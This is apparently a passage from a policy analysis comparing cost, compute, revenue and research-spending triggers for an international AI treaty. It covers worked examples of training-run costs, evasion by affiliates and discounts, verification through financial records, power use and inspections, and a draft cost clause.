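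The report also warns against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. It cites an earlier AI rule in New York that did this, and few companies visibly complied with it. SB 1047 would have had a similar weakness because it left the cost assessment to developers.

Bommasani and colleagues see more promise in tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and in measures of its use, such as the number of commercial customers. These are closer to what regulators worry about, but the results come late. The researchers acknowledge that a developer can hardly follow rules on training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied.

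### Revenue

Appenzeller and Perault prefer revenue because it measures success with customers rather than spending on development. A company with large sales can pay for lawyers and auditors, and a revenue trigger avoids having to divide a model's cost among the firms that successively worked on it. Last year's accounts also show, before training begins, whether a company meets the threshold.

The suggested level is very high. The examples given are a $550 billion cutoff in a congressional bill on online markets and a $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, so a $100 billion threshold would almost certainly have exempted one of the world's leading AI developers that year. A lower threshold is possible, and the American laws that use revenue set it at $500 million.

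A treaty that used revenue as its trigger could miss dangerous models, because a developer can build one without earning anything from it. A nuclear weapons laboratory could do the example run on its own supercomputer and report no revenue. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could pay for 14 such runs at $2 per chip-hour. If a developer gives its model away, whether the rule applies depends on the developer's other revenue. Meta's advertising revenue would bring its open Llama models under the rule, while the universities behind Apertus would probably stay outside it however capable their next model was.

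The California report makes the related point that a fairly small organisation, such as DeepSeek, can build a very influential model. It also notes that a threshold based on company size can cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by also requiring 10^26 operations. A treaty could likewise exempt governments and non-profit bodies from the revenue test and judge them by compute alone, but the revenue test would then not apply in the cases that rival states care about most. Sparing small firms is mainly a domestic aim, since another government has little reason to care whether a laboratory makes money.

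### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their sample text counts activity intended to produce models with broad abilities comparable to human thinking. They prefer a trigger based on the developer because some risks don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm from theft by a foreign government, or its safety systems from sabotage by an employee. Regulating the whole company also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

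A yearly total is less sensitive to small errors if few developers are close to the threshold. Doubling or halving the research computing bills of MiniMax, Z.ai or OpenAI would not move any of them across $1 billion. Larger Chinese companies may well be closer to the threshold, but a yearly total still has an advantage over a trigger of $100 million for a single run.

The proposal can still miss the example run if the developer is efficient and spends little on other research computing. At $2 per chip-hour, a developer that does one such run a year spends $140 million on final training. If its ratio of other research computing to final training matches OpenAI's in 2024, the total is about $1.46 billion and the rule applies. If the ratio matches MiniMax's, the total is about $620 million, and the rule doesn't apply unless salaries and other costs add $380 million.

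Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about a broader version of this problem, that rules for the largest spenders will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for those developers. A treaty trigger based on research spending would also face all the same difficulties with prices and currencies, since converting a Chinese budget at PPP rather than at market exchange rates roughly doubles it. A trigger that covers what a company "plans to spend" gives early notice at home, where a regulator can demand budget papers, but a foreign inspector would struggle to disprove a company's account of its plans.

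The table compares the four triggers, taking cost to mean what the developer actually paid.

| Test | Cost | Compute | Revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | Only as a forecast of prices and chip-hours | As a fairly reliable forecast | Yes, from last year's accounts | Last year's total, or a plan for this year |
| Same across countries | Poor | Good, once states agree which operations count | Good for commercial companies | Poor, especially if salaries count |
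| Hard to evade | Weak against discounts and related suppliers | Strong for one large run, weaker for distillation | Weak if the developer sells nothing | Weak if affiliates in several countries share the work |
| Checkable by another state | Only with access to contracts | Possible from hardware, with methods still under development | Good where auditors check public accounts | Difficult below the company total |
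| Related to risk | Weak | Moderate, and perhaps declining | Very weak | Weak for one model, better for a company's overall activity |

Compute is the best first filter for models, and revenue is the least suitable treaty trigger. Research spending is a reasonable addition if the treaty also regulates how companies guard their secrets or use models internally.

### Joining cost to compute

SB 1047 covered a model only if it passed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so the cost test could only exempt models that the compute test would have covered. The exemption helps small firms, but in a treaty it would also give states an easy way to avoid the limits. If inspectors could show from power records that a run passed 10^26 operations, the state could admit this, report a cost of $95 million and still comply.

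If a treaty covers any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a cost threshold, the cost test can only add to the models covered by the compute test. A state that wants to keep a training run outside the treaty has to get both compute and cost below their thresholds. The cost test catches some projects whose compute is hidden or bought from outside, but it also covers some that are expensive but use little compute.

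Casper and colleagues argue for separate triggers of this kind for two reasons. First, developers can trade compute for money. Generating data by machine takes a lot of computing but is cheap, while paying people to produce it is expensive and takes no chips. Second, either measure can be used when the other is missing. A developer that buys answers from someone else's model may not know how much computing they took, but it knows how much it paid.

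Developers can substitute human labour for computing, but this is a good reason for an OR rule only if the rule counts spending on labour. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations, worth $90 million at $1.42 per chip-hour, and pays a contractor $20 million for worked examples. A rule that counts both costs would apply, because the total is $110 million. The American bills counted only the cost of computing, which is $90 million here. Casper and colleagues' argument needs a broader definition of cost than the one they give. They count purchases, but their definition of development excludes human labour, so the developer might avoid the rule by hiring the contractor's writers as employees.

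Buying answers from another company's model is a better case for the OR rule. Take a developer that trains a student model with 5 × 10^25 operations, for $70 million at $2 per chip-hour, and spends $40 million on answers from a rival's closed model. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, it receives 4 trillion tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training takes, because there is no backward pass. If the rival's model has 100 billion active parameters, the answers took:

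**2 × (100 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP**

Counting the compute used to generate the rival's answers raises the compute total by less than 2 percent, to about half of a 10^26 trigger, even if the rival discloses everything. The cost total is $110 million. The student model may get much of its ability from those answers, and only the cost trigger gives them much weight.

Casper and colleagues call the cost of such purchases unambiguous and auditable, which is true when the seller is unrelated to the developer. But a rival that owns shares in the developer could charge $25 million for the same answers, bringing the total down to $95 million.

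### When one price applies to everyone

A treaty could remove most disputes about cost by assigning each type of chip a price that applies to every developer. The table uses $2 for an H100.

| How the developer obtained the example run | Cost by its own figures | Cost at the treaty price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns, with a six-year life, plus electricity | $64 million | $140 million |
| Chips from an affiliate at $1.35 an hour | $95 million | $140 million |
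| Chips from an unrelated cloud company at $4 an hour | $281 million | $140 million |
| Free use of a public data centre | Nothing | $140 million |
| 500 million yuan, converted at the market rate | $75 million | $140 million |
| 500 million yuan, converted at PPP | $147 million | $140 million |

Ownership, transfer prices, subsidies and currencies no longer matter, because nothing the developer paid enters the calculation. What remains is:

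**notional cost = sum over chip types of (chip-hours × treaty price)**

If the parties also set each chip's price in proportion to its speed, the notional cost is a fixed price multiplied by the operations the chips could have done at full speed. The dollar trigger is then effectively a compute trigger. An H100 can do 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour, so at $2 an hour the fixed price is 56 cents per 10^18 possible operations. A $100 million trigger corresponds to 1.78 × 10^26 possible operations, or 7.1 × 10^25 actual ones at 40 percent utilisation.

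Lowering the price set in the treaty from $2 to $1.50 would raise the equivalent threshold from 7.1 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, so a state that wanted a looser rule would argue for a lower treaty price.

Notional cost still differs from compute because it rises when utilisation falls. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 79 percent as fast as an H100, so its treaty price would be $1.58 an hour. The example run would cost $140 million on these chips at 40 percent utilisation and about $225 million at 25 percent. China could reasonably complain that the treaty penalised its developers for less mature software. But inspectors would need only the type of chip, the hours and the purpose, and would not have to estimate how much of each chip's capacity went into useful work.

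A compute trigger needs the same facts, so putting a price on chip-hours doesn't make them easier to verify. The reason to keep a dollar figure is that it can include inputs that a count of operations omits or barely reflects, such as human-made data and purchased answers. If the treaty leaves those out, it would be simpler to use compute directly.

### What financial records can show

Financial monitoring plays a small role in research on verifying AI agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for finding forbidden training runs or data centres, one of which is financial intelligence. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and governments would compare the payments with customs records. The paper cites a US case in which one bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery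 scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. Buyers could try to avoid detection by using shell companies.

This method is better at finding a cluster than at estimating what a training run cost. Buying the 16,384 chips for the example run at the listed price would require a payment of about $708 million, which a bank would be unlikely to miss. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would mean six monthly payments of about $23 million, which would look much like other cloud bills. If the developer bought its chips three years earlier, there may be no new payment to detect. None of these records shows which model the chips trained.

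*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance when a project uses thousands of chips for several months, as the example run does. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The list does not include financial audits. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think each method could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that the hardware methods could probably be circumvented until researchers solve a number of open problems.

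Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors' visits to data centres can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War, and suggests limiting visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips for signs that someone has tampered with remote monitoring. Such visits would help verify declared chip-hours, but they wouldn't show whether the compute was bought at a discount.

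Electricity use provides another check on a declared cost. Under the earlier assumptions about servers and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.03 kilowatts, so the example run needs about 72 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared $95 million at the treaty price would be claiming 47.5 million chip-hours, which need only 49 gigawatt-hours. A meter at the site could detect the 23 gigawatt-hour difference, though the developer might say that the rest of the power went to serving customers. Wasil and colleagues warn that rough energy measurements may catch only large violations. They also note that economists have checked China's reported growth against its energy use.

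Auditors could still help verify purchases. Casper and colleagues propose that developers produce an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exemption. An auditor can test whether the total follows from the invoices and whether the invoices match bank payments. It is much harder to find an invoice that someone kept off the books, or to learn that a supplier secretly received shares.

An insider may be the best source of evidence about false cost reports. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people received $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. An accountant at an AI developer could similarly know that a cost report was false, but would take a far greater risk by revealing it if the country's government had ordered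 the deception.

### A cost clause that could work

The most defensible cost clause would stand beside a compute trigger, joined to it by OR. It might say something like this:

1. The treaty applies to a model once the developer's listed inputs exceed $100 million. The developer means the whole consolidated group, together with any formal partners in the project.
2. The listed inputs are chip-hours for the final training run, for training a teacher model and for producing synthetic data, plus purchased data and purchased model outputs.
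3. Chip-hours count at the price in the treaty's published schedule, whoever owns the chips. Purchases count at the invoice price, or at the supplier's public price if the supplier belongs to the group or holds shares in the developer.
4. The price schedule and exchange rates in force on the day training starts apply until it ends.
5. The developer files an itemised forecast before training and a final account afterwards. Auditors from another party may compare both with invoices, power records and data-centre logs.

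The clause leaves out failed experiments, which inspectors would find hard to trace. It also leaves out salaries, which removes most of the need for PPP but lets a developer avoid counting the cost of training examples by having its own staff write them. The definition of a developer follows Casper and colleagues, who include formal partners so that companies can't split one model among themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. A cost clause badly needs that rule, because a developer with something to hide would otherwise do best to refuse inspectors access to its accounts.

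A cost trigger needs a separate rule for open models. Casper and colleagues would not count the cost of models and data that anyone can download, but they suggest counting anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began. A developer could avoid this rule by publishing a $90 million base model, waiting seven months and spending $60 million on further training. The delay would put the developer at a disadvantage, since the largest training runs more than double in size in seven months at the growth rate Heim and Koessler cite, and competitors could use the base model in the meantime. A period longer than six months would catch more of these cases.

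Even under a carefully written treaty, the parties would argue about the price of a chip that only its designer uses, and about whether a company that shares engineers with a developer is a formal partner. They would also argue about what the chips were used for, because producing synthetic data and answering customers' questions are the same kind of computation, often done on the same machines. Three weeks of either on 16,384 H100s comes to 8.3 million chip-hours, or $16.5 million at the treaty price. If the rest of the project cost $90 million, producing synthetic data would bring it under the treaty and answering customers' questions would not, though both would use the same amount of power.
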